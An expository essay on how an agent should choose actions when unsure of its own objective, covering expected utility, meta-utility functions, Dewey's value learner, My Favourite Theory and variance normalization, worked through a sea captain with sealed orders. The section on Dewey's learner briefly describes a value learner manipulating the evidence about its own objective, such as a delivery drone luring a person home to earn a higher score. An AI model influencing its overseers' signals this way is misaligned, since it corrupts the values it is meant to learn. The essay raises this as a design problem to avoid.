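# Choosing actions when you do not know your own objective

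## What it means not to know your own objective

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when you cannot be sure what will happen. Its standard cases involve somebody who knows what they want but lacks some fact, such as a farmer who wants a good harvest but cannot foresee the rain. But an agent may also have to act before it knows what it is trying to achieve. People do this when they choose a course of study before they know what they will care about, or when they give money away while unsure how much they owe to strangers. Some AI researchers want to build systems that start out not knowing their goal and have to learn it.

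An agent that does not know its own objective can choose actions in two broad ways. It can list the objectives it might have, work out what each one recommends and weigh the results. Or it can look, without making a list, for actions that would be worth taking whatever the objective turned out to be, as a traveller with no destination yet might renew a passport.

### Agents, utilities and credences

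An agent is anything, human or not, that acts in order to reach a goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) defines it roughly this way, and allows the goal to concern anything the agent is aware of, from its own inputs to distant physical objects. An objective is what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, as opposed to the means it uses to get there. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess, played against itself for a few hours and came to treat its queen as precious. It will still give the queen away whenever the sacrifice wins the game, because winning is its objective and the queen is a means to it.

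A utility function is an objective written as a number for each outcome, higher being better. A credence is the probability an agent gives to something it is unsure of. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible result by the agent's credence in that result, and add up. Say a captain wants to deliver a cargo quickly. The short passage is worth 10 if it is free of ice and 0 if it is blocked, and the long way round is worth 6 in any weather. With a credence of 0.7 that the passage is clear, the short route has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the captain takes it. In symbols:

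EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Here a is the action, w is a way the world might be, P(w) is the agent's credence in w, and U(a, w) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in w.

In this formula, P represents all of the agent's uncertainty, and U is fully specified before the agent starts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents this as the model economists and game theorists use. The agent updates its beliefs on new evidence by Bayes's rule, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Because beliefs have to fit what is true and goals have to fit what is good, one might expect them to need different mathematics. Whether they do becomes important when the agent is uncertain about U instead of P.

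### Ignorance of the facts and ignorance of the objective

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, she may not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more research on bed nets would not settle that.

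London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call doubt about the state of the world epistemic and doubt about one's own values axiological. They point out that existing theory deals with epistemic doubt more fully than with axiological doubt. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under fairly broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. His well-known theorem takes the agent's values as given, and so do the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility.

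Many philosophers nevertheless think that the same tools should cover both empirical and moral uncertainty. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Analogical View. The case for it is mostly simplicity. People use the same decision theory for the weather and for elections, so they would need a reason to use a different one for morality. Makins is broadly sympathetic, but objects that existing versions use only the values that moral theories supply and leave out what the agent wants. Alice's wants matter here too, because her doubt about what morality requires is doubt about her own objective only to the extent that she aims to do what morality requires. If she mostly wants dinner, she can be clear about her objective while being quite unsure about ethics.

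### Four ways of not knowing

Navies used to send ships out under sealed orders, which the captain could open only on a certain date or at a certain position. This is a convenient model of not knowing your own objective, because a captain with sealed orders can be ignorant in more than one way.

Suppose the captain knows that the envelope holds one of three orders. The captain's objective is fixed, but any of the three could be it, so each is a candidate objective. Daniel Dewey proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems in 2011. The LessWrong entry *value learning* quotes Dewey's proposal, in which designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, instead of the usual single function. Petersen imagines such a machine being 3 per cent confident in one utility function, 17 per cent in another, and so on. The candidates need not be broad or complete.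 MacAskill and colleagues allow a "theory" to be a single disputed consideration, such as whether killing is any worse than letting die, and do not require precise credences.

Or suppose the captain has no idea what sort of order to expect, and knows only that the objective is whatever the envelope contains. This is indirect specification, in which a description or procedure fixes the objective but the agent has not computed the result. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), similarly imagines telling a machine to realize the values described in an envelope and letting it work out what they are. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano does not know his own utility function, so he defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 21* gives an everyday example,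 wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs.

The captain may also divide all credence among three possible orders when the envelope holds a fourth that nobody on board has thought of. However much evidence comes in, it will only shift credence among those three, never to the right one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* raised this worry about Dewey's scheme, asking why anyone should expect the pool of utility functions to include an adequate one. London and Mohseni describe a catch-all entry that theorists use for actions an agent has not yet contemplated, and one could add a similar entry for objectives. But "something else" doesn't specify an objective, so the captain can't use it to rate an action.

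An agent may also not know its objective because whoever sets it has not decided what they want, or has stated it too vaguely to follow. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives the example of a goal to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction does not settle whether to count staples, or clips 20 nanometres long that are too small to hold any paper, and more facts about staples would not settle it either. Petersen borrows an idea from ethics called specificationism, which holds that some practical reasoning consists of making an overly abstract end more specific. London and Mohseni report that the philosopher Isaac Levi gave two reasons why someone's values might be unresolved: the person has not had time to reconcile them, or no unique rate of exchange between them exists. *Subjective functions* (2025) is more radical, and starts from people's ability to create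 new objectives as they go. It studies agents whose objective depends on their own internal state rather than on a task given from outside.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Petersen notes that when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, this can be described either as a change in what he ultimately wants or as the discovery of a better means to a happiness he wanted all along. On the first reading his objective was open to revision, while on the second it had a description from the start. The distinctions still matter for choosing actions, because a captain with three possible orders can assign credences to them, while a captain whose order sheet is blank has nothing yet to be right or wrong about.

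### Wanting "whatever my objective turns out to be"

Suppose two captains have sealed orders that they expect will send them north. The first wants to go north, and the second wants to carry out the orders, whatever they are. They may steer the same course until they open the orders. If the orders are to go south, the second captain will turn the ship round, but the first has no reason to. Even before they open the orders, a reliable rumour about the contents would be useful to the second captain, while the first would find it merely interesting.

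In philosophy, a de re desire is for the thing itself, and a de dicto desire is for whatever fits a description. De dicto desires have a poor reputation in ethics. Michael Smith argued that a good person cares directly about things like a friend's welfare, and that a desire to "do whatever is right" is a kind of fetish. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025) challenges this charge. Smith was criticizing the view that judging an act right moves a person only if she also has some separate desire. His objection is strongest when the agent already knows what is right, and much weaker when she does not. Alice has two direct concerns that conflict, her evening and the children. If she has no wish to get the answer right, it is hard to see why she would stop to think.

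An argument that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma also concludes that an agent able to learn its objective must have a desire of this form. Learning means correcting something against a standard. If an agent corrects its final goal against a standard, that standard was its real final goal and the thing it corrected was only a means. If it changes the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and does not count as learning, so in neither case does the agent learn a final goal. Bostrom accepts this conclusion for his envelope machine. Its goal, "realize what is in the envelope", stays fixed, and learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal."

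Petersen tries to avoid both sides of the dilemma by suggesting that the standard could be overall coherence among the agent's beliefs and aims. Coherence is substantial enough to guide revision and, in his view, too formal to count as a goal. It rules out some objectives, such as one that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres. But many incompatible ways of specifying "paperclip" are coherent, so coherence alone will often leave the objective open. Bostrom's answer seems better for an agent whose objective is already fixed, and it has a simple formal version.

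### The meta-utility function

A meta-utility function is a fixed rule that determines an agent's objective from facts the agent may not yet know. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an agent that values a slice of cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he did not. The agent does not know how much it values cake because it does not know who shot Kennedy, which is a historical fact it can look up.

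U₁ is the utility function that rates cake at 8, and U₂ is the one that rates it at 10. The meta-utility function M takes an outcome x and a world w, and returns U₁(x) if Oswald did it in w and U₂(x) if not. M is an ordinary utility function over fuller descriptions of what happens, such as "the agent eats cake, and Oswald was the gunman". All the uncertainty is back in P, where the standard formula can handle it. *Math for AI safety* uses the same method for an agent that is unsure of the laws by which its world changes. The agent can treat the unknown parameters of those laws as part of the world's hidden state, and then learn them as it learns everything else.

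Yudkowsky adds that the agent will be motivated to study history, but this is true only if the result could change one of its choices. If the shop also sells pie, worth 9 in every world, then the agent should eat cake in one kind of world and pie in the other, so studying history is useful. If the alternative is a biscuit worth 5, cake is better in both kinds of world, and the agent gains nothing by studying history. An agent with all the accessible evidence would arrive at what Yudkowsky, in *Ideal target*, calls the ideal target, which is the utilities that hold in the actual world, or the best estimate of them that the evidence allows.

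The Arbital entry on moral uncertainty gives an example in which an agent can never learn its objective. A fair quantum coin lands inside a sealed box and is then destroyed by explosives. The objective is U₁ if the coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out will behave exactly as if it had one certain utility function, 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂. Yudkowsky concludes that moral uncertainty works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

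It is hard to name an observation that would settle what Alice owes to strangers. If there is none, her doubt affects her conduct in the same way as a steady, moderate concern for them would. One reply is that Alice can also learn by reasoning. She is a bounded agent, meaning one with limited computation, memory, data or time, so she can change her mind by following an argument through without seeing anything new. The result also depends on the agent averaging the two functions, and there are other rules it could use.

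The device works only if somebody supplies the rule, and Petersen objects that Bostrom's version pushes much of the problem back a step. The rule also has to fix how a gain under one objective compares with a gain under another, since the 8 and the 10 can be compared only if they are in the same unit. Finally, the device cannot turn an objective that is not yet settled into an unknown fact, because M is then undefined for some worlds.

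### Branching and abstract reasoning

Branching means supposing that each candidate objective in turn is the true one, evaluating every action under it, and then combining the results by some rule. The most familiar rule is a weighted average. *cake or death*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, states this rule for an agent unsure of both facts and values, so the average covers every pair of a possible world and a possible utility function. Branching uses the full content of each objective, so the agent needs a list of candidates, a way to evaluate actions under each one, and usually credences in them.

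Abstract reasoning, also called content-insensitive reasoning, means choosing by an argument that holds for every objective of a given kind, or nearly every one, without considering each objective separately. For example, an agent might seek more time or information because it will probably do better with them whatever it wants. Things that are useful for a wide range of objectives are called convergent means. Saying that an argument holds for "nearly every" objective requires a measure over objectives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) provides one by modelling ignorance of an agent's goals as a utility function drawn at random. The draw must be symmetric, so that it favours no outcome in advance, and the function must almost surely not rate all outcomes alike, since an agent with such a function would in effect have no goals. An abstract reasoner treats its own unknown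 objective the way the paper treats the objective of an agent seen from outside.

### The sealed-orders example

The ship's captain must act today but cannot open the envelope until later. It contains one of three orders: go north, go south, or guard the harbour. The captain assigns these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and can choose among three actions. Each entry in the table is the utility of an action if the order heading that column is the real one.

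| Action today | Go north (credence 0.5) | Go south (credence 0.3) | Guard the harbour (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail north | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sail south | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuel and wait | 70 | 70 | 100 |

A ship that refuels and waits can still go north or south once the captain has read the order, but it arrives late, which reduces its gain by 30. If the order is to guard the harbour, waiting in port is what the admiralty wanted. A ship that has sailed the wrong way achieves nothing. The table assumes that gains under different candidate objectives can be compared on a common scale, so 100 for a voyage north counts as much as 100 for a voyage south.

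No action is best under every order. Sailing north is best if the order is to go north, sailing south if it is to go south, and refuelling only if it is to guard the harbour. A captain who branches therefore needs a rule for combining the three orders. A captain who reasons abstractly can correctly say that fuel and time are useful under any of the orders. But waiting has a drawback under two of them, and the usefulness of fuel does not by itself show that waiting is worthwhile.

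## Listing the candidate objectives and weighing them

The captain's table already lists the candidate orders, the credence in each, and the score of every action under every order. To combine them by a weighted average, the captain takes each action in turn, multiplies each score by the credence in that order, and adds up the products. The action with the largest total wins. In symbols:

V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Uᵢ(a)

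Here pᵢ is the credence in candidate i, and Uᵢ(a) is the utility of action a if candidate i is the real objective. The captain's three actions come out as follows:

- Sail north: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 50
- Sail south: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 30
- Refuel and wait: 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76

So the captain should clearly refuel, despite being 80 per cent sure that another action would be better under the order in the envelope.

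The rule can even choose an action that is certain to be second best. MacAskill and colleagues call it maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. In their example, a doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a vial each would bring both to 49. Susan is evenly split between thinking that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and thinking that it counts as much as human welfare. On the first view, treating Anne is worth 50, treating Charlotte 0 and splitting the drug 49. On the second, these options are worth 50, 100 and 98. The averages are 50, 50 and 73.5, so Susan should split the drug. She knows that this is a slight mistake whichever view is right, but giving the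 whole vial to either patient risks a very large one.

### When the average becomes the objective

Suppose the envelope falls overboard, and the captain will never learn what was in it. Refuelling is no longer worth 76, because that figure depended on the captain reading the order later and acting on it. After refuelling, the ship can leave late for the north, which is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35, leave late for the south, worth 0.3 × 70 = 21, or stay and guard the harbour, worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Sailing north at once is worth 50, more than any of these, so the captain should go today.

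Now imagine another captain who has no doubts about the objective at all. This one values a prompt arrival in the north at 50 and a late one at 35, a prompt arrival in the south at 30 and a late one at 21, and a guarded harbour at 20. The two captains will rank their options identically, even when wind and ice make the outcomes uncertain. To see why, write x for an outcome and P(x | a) for the probability that action a leads to it. If the outcome carries no news about which candidate is the real one, then

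Σᵢ pᵢ Σₓ P(x | a) Uᵢ(x) = Σₓ P(x | a) Σᵢ pᵢ Uᵢ(x) = Σₓ P(x | a) Ū(x)

On the left, the captain computes an action's expected utility under each candidate and then averages the results. On the right, the captain first averages the candidates into a single utility function, Ū, and then computes the action's expected utility under it. The two results must be equal because the order of addition doesn't matter. An agent that will learn nothing more about its objective should therefore act as if its objective were the credence-weighted average of the candidates.

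The result also covers long sequences of actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a 2007 proof by Ramachandran and Amir about agents that collect rewards step by step. A policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is best under an uncertain reward function exactly when it is best under the mean of that function. Arbital's example of the coin in the sealed box is the special case with two candidate objectives and equal credence in each.

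Another argument for averaging starts from a theorem about groups of people rather than from credences. The economist John Harsanyi proved the theorem in 1955, and Hänni and Popper (2023) apply it in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*. They treat the candidates as members of a group, each with its own preferences among gambles. Suppose that the candidates' preferences and the agent's own all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that whenever every candidate ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the agent does too. Then the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the candidates' utility functions, plus a constant, with no negative weights.

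The theorem does not determine the weights. They can be the agent's credences, or they can be 1 for one candidate and 0 for all the others. But the theorem requires the agent to use the same weights for all its choices as long as its credences stay the same.

### When the credences will change

With the envelope safely on board, waiting is again worth 35 + 21 + 20 = 76, because the captain can read the order and then do what it requires. The captain with the fixed average objective still sails north for 50 and has no use for the envelope. Under the average objective, a late arrival in the north is worth 35, but a captain who has opened the order needs to know that it is worth 70 under one order and nothing under the other two, and the average no longer shows this.

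More generally, an agent that will learn nothing has to choose one action for all the candidates, so the best it can get is the largest of the averages. An agent that learns its objective first can choose a different action for each candidate. It gets the average of the largest values, which is never smaller:

maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ Uᵢ(a) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ maxₐ Uᵢ(a)

For a ship that has already refuelled, the left side is 35 and the right side is 76.

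An agent usually gets evidence about its objective gradually, and some of that evidence depends on what it does. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose state is a pair, (s, i), where s is the visible situation and i is the true candidate, which stays hidden. The agent starts with credences over i and revises them by Bayes's rule after each observation. It scores an action by its immediate utility, averaged over the candidates, plus the expected value of the situation and revised credences that follow. The average objective still gives the right value for immediate gains, but a good plan has to allow for that average changing as the agent revises its credences.

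*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets up a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. Finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the parameter is the recipe the person wants to cook, and the robot learns about it by watching the person. The number of joint moves to consider in the POMDP grows exponentially with the number of candidate recipes.

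In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent acts without knowing the true reward function, then learns it at a random time. Roughly, the best policy balances the return the agent expects before that time against its expected ability to do well afterwards, whichever function turns out to be the true one. If the agent never learns the function, only the first of these matters, and the agent is back to maximizing the fixed average. The captain who waits in port gives up some expected return before learning the objective for a greater expected ability to do well afterwards.

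### Dewey's value learner

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave the first formulation of this idea in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. Dewey argued against plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes a reward signal, because maximizing specific rewards can differ from maximizing what the designers value (see the entry on *value learning*). In Dewey's alternative, the agent uses its experience to update the probabilities it assigns to a pool of utility functions.

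In simplified notation, Dewey's agent picks the action a that maximizes

Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, from its beginning to the end of its plan, and U is one of the utility functions in the pool. The agent scores every history that could follow from the action by averaging the utility functions, weighting each by the credence it would have in that function if the history happened. It then weights each score by how likely the history is.

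The post *value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who is either at work or at home. The correct utility function depends on where the person is. In histories where the drone sees the person at the office, the function that rewards an office delivery gets nearly all the weight. The drone can therefore work out that checking the location first would let it deliver to the right place, without a separate instruction to gather information. For the ship, the same calculation gives 76 for refuelling, from three histories in which the captain reads the order and follows it.

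The formula doesn't specify where P(U | h) comes from. If the credences are the agent's honest estimates of a fact it cannot alter, such as what somebody wrote in an envelope last month, the agent can learn its objective but can't influence it. Whatever the agent does, its expected later credence in each candidate equals its present credence. However, the drone might be able to change the person's location. If a home delivery scores 10 and an office delivery scores 6, the drone scores higher by luring the person home before it sets off.

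*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The first design for a value learner can therefore go wrong even when its list of candidate objectives is complete and its arithmetic is correct. The designer has to make sure that the learner's credences track something outside its control, or that it gains nothing by influencing them.

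### Why treat values like facts

Maximizing expected value is the standard rule under uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues extend it to uncertainty about values. They start from the idea behind the Analogical View, that treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently would be arbitrary.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to speak of the chance that a moral claim is true, even if moral truths, if there are any, are necessary. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. That digit is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, and they leave that problem for another time.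 Any account of how people should reason about calculations they haven't finished has to solve the same problem.

Their best argument concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a question of fact, or about what makes something a person, a question of value. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be very important for her to find out which kind she has before she orders lunch, which seems bizarre.

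The argument supports treating uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts more firmly than it supports averaging across moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues are open to the view that people should give extra weight to bad outcomes when they take risks, and would then apply that view to moral risks too. They also limit averaging to cases where the agent has definite credences and can compare gains under different theories in the same unit.

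Critics often complain that averaging lets an unlikely but demanding candidate determine the choice. Peter Singer argued that failing to give much of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. If giving is at least permissible on every view, then any credence in Singer's conclusion seems to oblige Alice to give. MacAskill and colleagues reply that other views may include a reason for her to spend the money on herself or her family, which she has to weigh against Singer's. For a gift of $3,200, which they estimate is roughly what it costs to save a child's life, they suggest that wrongly keeping the money is at least ten times as serious as needlessly giving it away, and perhaps less than a hundred times. Averaging would then favor giving if Alice's credence in Singer's view were above about 0.1 at ten times, or about 0.01 at a hundred times, so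 not every possibility is enough to decide the matter, though both thresholds are still low.

### Following only the most credible candidate

A simpler rule is to act on the candidate with the highest credence and ignore the rest. Philosophers call it My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. Under this rule the captain sails north, because 0.5 is the largest of the three credences, for an expected value of 50 instead of 76.

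Hänni and Popper give an example in which the stakes differ more sharply. Eating meat gives a person 10 units of benefit and does 100 units of harm to an animal. The person has a credence of 0.8 that animals don't count and 0.2 that they count fully. Under the favourite theory, the person should eat the meat, but the expected value of eating it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, compared with 0 for not eating it.

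Defenders reply that such figures assume an exchange rate between theories, which the theories don't provide. This is a serious reply in ethics, but it doesn't help the captain, whose table already has a common scale.

The rule also has a problem unrelated to scales, which is that its choice can depend on how finely the orders are divided. Suppose the captain remembers that orders to go north come in two versions, one requiring a blue pennant on arrival and the other a red one. The 0.5 credence in going north splits into 0.25 for each version. The most credible single order is now to go south, at 0.3, so the ship turns round because of the pennant's colour. The expected-value rule still gives 50 for sailing north, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 0.5 × 100.

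Gustafsson and Torpman answered this objection by counting two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This removes the arbitrariness, but the captain will have to choose a pennant, so the two northern orders count as separate and the ship still goes south. MacAskill and colleagues raise the same problem with an agent who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ slightly over how much more. All 98 favour the same option, but under the rule the agent must do the opposite.

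Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, defends the rule against this example with a dilemma. The objector may think people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that policy can lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Or the objector may feel that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

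The dilemma seems to miss a third possibility. Someone who averages can count the 98 versions together for this choice, because they all favour the same option, and count them separately for a choice on which they differ, so no permanent grouping is necessary. But this reply is available only to someone who accepts comparisons between theories, and the favourite-theory rule was attractive mainly because it avoided them.

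Gustafsson nevertheless gives up the rule, for a reason that does not depend on comparisons. Imagine an agent who has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory gains, the agent will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. An agent following My Favourite Theory takes the risky option in either case. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the expected value of following the rule is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is the same if the second theory is true. Always taking the safe option would give 4 on either theory, so the rule commits the agent to a plan that is worse on both.

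Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value may be the best approach even if the exchange rate between theories is arbitrary, as long as the agent always uses the same rate. For an agent that expects to learn about its objective, this is a stronger objection than the one about splitting, because changing how candidates are counted will not remove it.

### When branching beats a policy of preparing

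In the original example, a captain who always prepares first does as well as one who weighs the three possible orders, since both refuel. Their choices differ when one order becomes likely enough. Let p be the credence in the order to go north, and divide the rest equally between the other two. Sailing north has an expected value of 100p. Refuelling has an expected value of 70p + 70(1 − p)/2 + 100(1 − p)/2, which simplifies to 85 − 15p. Sailing north is therefore better when p is greater than 85/115, or about 0.74.

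| Credence in "go north" | Sail north | Refuel and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 77.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 74.5 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 73 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 71.5 |

At a credence of 0.9, a captain who always prepares loses 18.5 in expectation. Fuel is just as useful as before, but the ship will probably not need the flexibility that preparing provides. The favourite-theory rule errs in the other direction. A captain who follows it sails north as soon as p passes one third, which is too early until p reaches 0.74.

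The threshold also depends on what the captain believes about the less likely orders. If all the remaining credence is on going south, sailing north is the best choice once the credence in north exceeds 0.70. If it is all on guarding the harbour, the threshold rises to about 0.77, because waiting in port to refuel would fulfil the harbour order. With the original credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, refuelling stays ahead of sailing north unless arriving late loses more than 62.5 of the 100 points, rather than the 30 assumed so far.

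A captain does not need precise credences to use this method. Near the threshold, the two actions are worth almost the same, and the gap between them grows by only 1.15 points for each percentage point of credence. If the captain's estimate of p is off by 0.05, with the remaining credence still divided equally, the captain loses less than 6 points by choosing the wrong one of these two actions.

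## Candidate objectives with no common scale

The captain loses little from a small mistake about credences but can lose more from a mistake about units, and it isn't obvious what would count as getting the units right.

### Why the unit is only a convention

A utility function summarizes choices between gambles. Suppose a captain who is certain of the northern order rates a prompt arrival at 100, a late one at 70 and no arrival at 0. This means the captain is indifferent between a guaranteed late arrival and a 70 per cent chance of a prompt one. Ratings of 1,000, 700 and 0 describe exactly the same captain, because 700 is also 70 per cent of 1,000. In general, if U fits an agent's choices, then so does

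U′(x) = k × U(x) + c

for any positive k and any c. An agent with a single objective can ignore both constants. An agent that averages several candidates can ignore c, which adds the same amount to every action's total. It can't ignore k, which has the same effect as giving that candidate more credence. If the captain multiplies every northern payoff by 10, the totals become:

- Sail north: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500
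- Sail south: 0.3 × 100 = 30
- Refuel and wait: 0.5 × 700 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 391

The ship now goes north, although neither the orders nor the evidence has changed. Any factor above about 2.7 would have been enough.

Sometimes a fact determines the conversion factor between two objectives. If the admiralty really does think a northern voyage is ten times as important as a southern one, then it is correct to compare 500 with 391, and the captain should go. A meta-utility function can also determine the factor. Moral theories come with no such rule, and even closely related theories can be hard to compare.

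MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Both theories rate saving two similar people as exactly twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one person could serve as the shared unit, but the exchange rate would then depend on which person is chosen. Let the prioritarian value of a life be the square root of its length in years, and suppose a drug gives a dying patient nine more years. For a patient aged 16, the utilitarian gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a patient aged 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

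Tarsney (2018) is more hopeful in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, arguing that some classes of moral theories share principles strong enough to support precise comparisons within the class. Failures of comparison between very different theories therefore don't rule out hedging in general. The philosopher Jacob Ross wrote that if theories could not be compared, the result would be "the near impotence of practical reason". MacAskill and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent with less information should use a rule that requires less information. They look for such rules in voting theory, treating each candidate objective as a voter whose number of votes is the agent's credence in it.

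### Giving every candidate an equal say

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available action as equally good under every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This works for the captain, because scores under all three orders originally ran from 0 to 100. Rescaling cancels the factor of 10, and refuelling again scores highest.

Equating the extremes of each candidate's scale works less well when one candidate sorts nearly everything into two categories. For example, an agent might have 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the agent equates the extremes of the two scales, telling one lie counts as being as bad as causing all that agony. The agent then must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save a family. MacAskill and colleagues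 note that the same would hold if the credence in the ban were 0.000001 per cent.

Their alternative is to equalize variance, a measure of how widely a candidate's ratings spread around their average. The agent divides each candidate's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, and then averages as before:

V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Uᵢ(a) / σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of candidate i's ratings across the available actions. Under the northern order the ratings are 100, 0 and 70, with a mean of 56.7 and a standard deviation of 41.9. The southern order has the same three ratings in a different arrangement, so its standard deviation is also 41.9. The harbour order has a standard deviation of 47.1.

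| Action | Go north (0.5) | Go south (0.3) | Guard the harbour (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail north | 2.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Sail south | 0 | 2.39 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Refuel and wait | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.12 | 1.76 |

Multiplying the northern payoffs by 10 also multiplies their standard deviation by 10, so the table stays the same and the captain refuels.

Two arguments support using the standard deviation to measure spread. The first is geometrical. The northern ratings are the coordinates of a point, (100, 0, 70). A candidate that rated every action the same, such as (50, 50, 50), could never affect the choice. The distance from a candidate's point to the nearest point of that kind is therefore a reasonable measure of its influence, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose the agent has no idea how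 its credence will end up divided, and then becomes very slightly more confident in one candidate. The candidates have equal influence if this improves the expected choice, measured by that candidate's ratings, by the same amount whichever candidate it is. Equal variance is the only normalization that makes these improvements equal.

Andrew Sepielli objected to Lockhart's version on the grounds that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues accept this as a point about how theories actually compare. They use equal variance only when there is no fact about the comparison, because the agent then needs some way to avoid taking sides. The restriction matters because, if the admiralty does think the northern voyage ten times as important, equal variance would discard that information and keep the ship in port.

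The rule's choice also depends on which actions are listed. Suppose the captain could trade charts of the southern coast and plans of the harbour to the enemy for a northern pilot. This trade is worth 60 if the order is to go north and −900 under either other order. Refuelling is better under every order, so no sensible captain would make the trade. But listing it greatly increases the spread of the southern and harbour ratings, which reduces their influence, and sailing north now beats refuelling by 1.38 to 1.06.

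### Using only the rankings

Some candidates may not support even a statement about relative gaps. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone, without any sense in which one gap is larger than the other. For such cases they recommend the Borda count. Each action gets one point for every action a candidate ranks below it, and half a point for every tie, and the agent weights the points by credence:

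- Sail north: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1
- Sail south: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7
- Refuel and wait: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

Refuelling wins narrowly, and multiplying the northern payoffs by 10 makes no difference, because it leaves the ranking alone.

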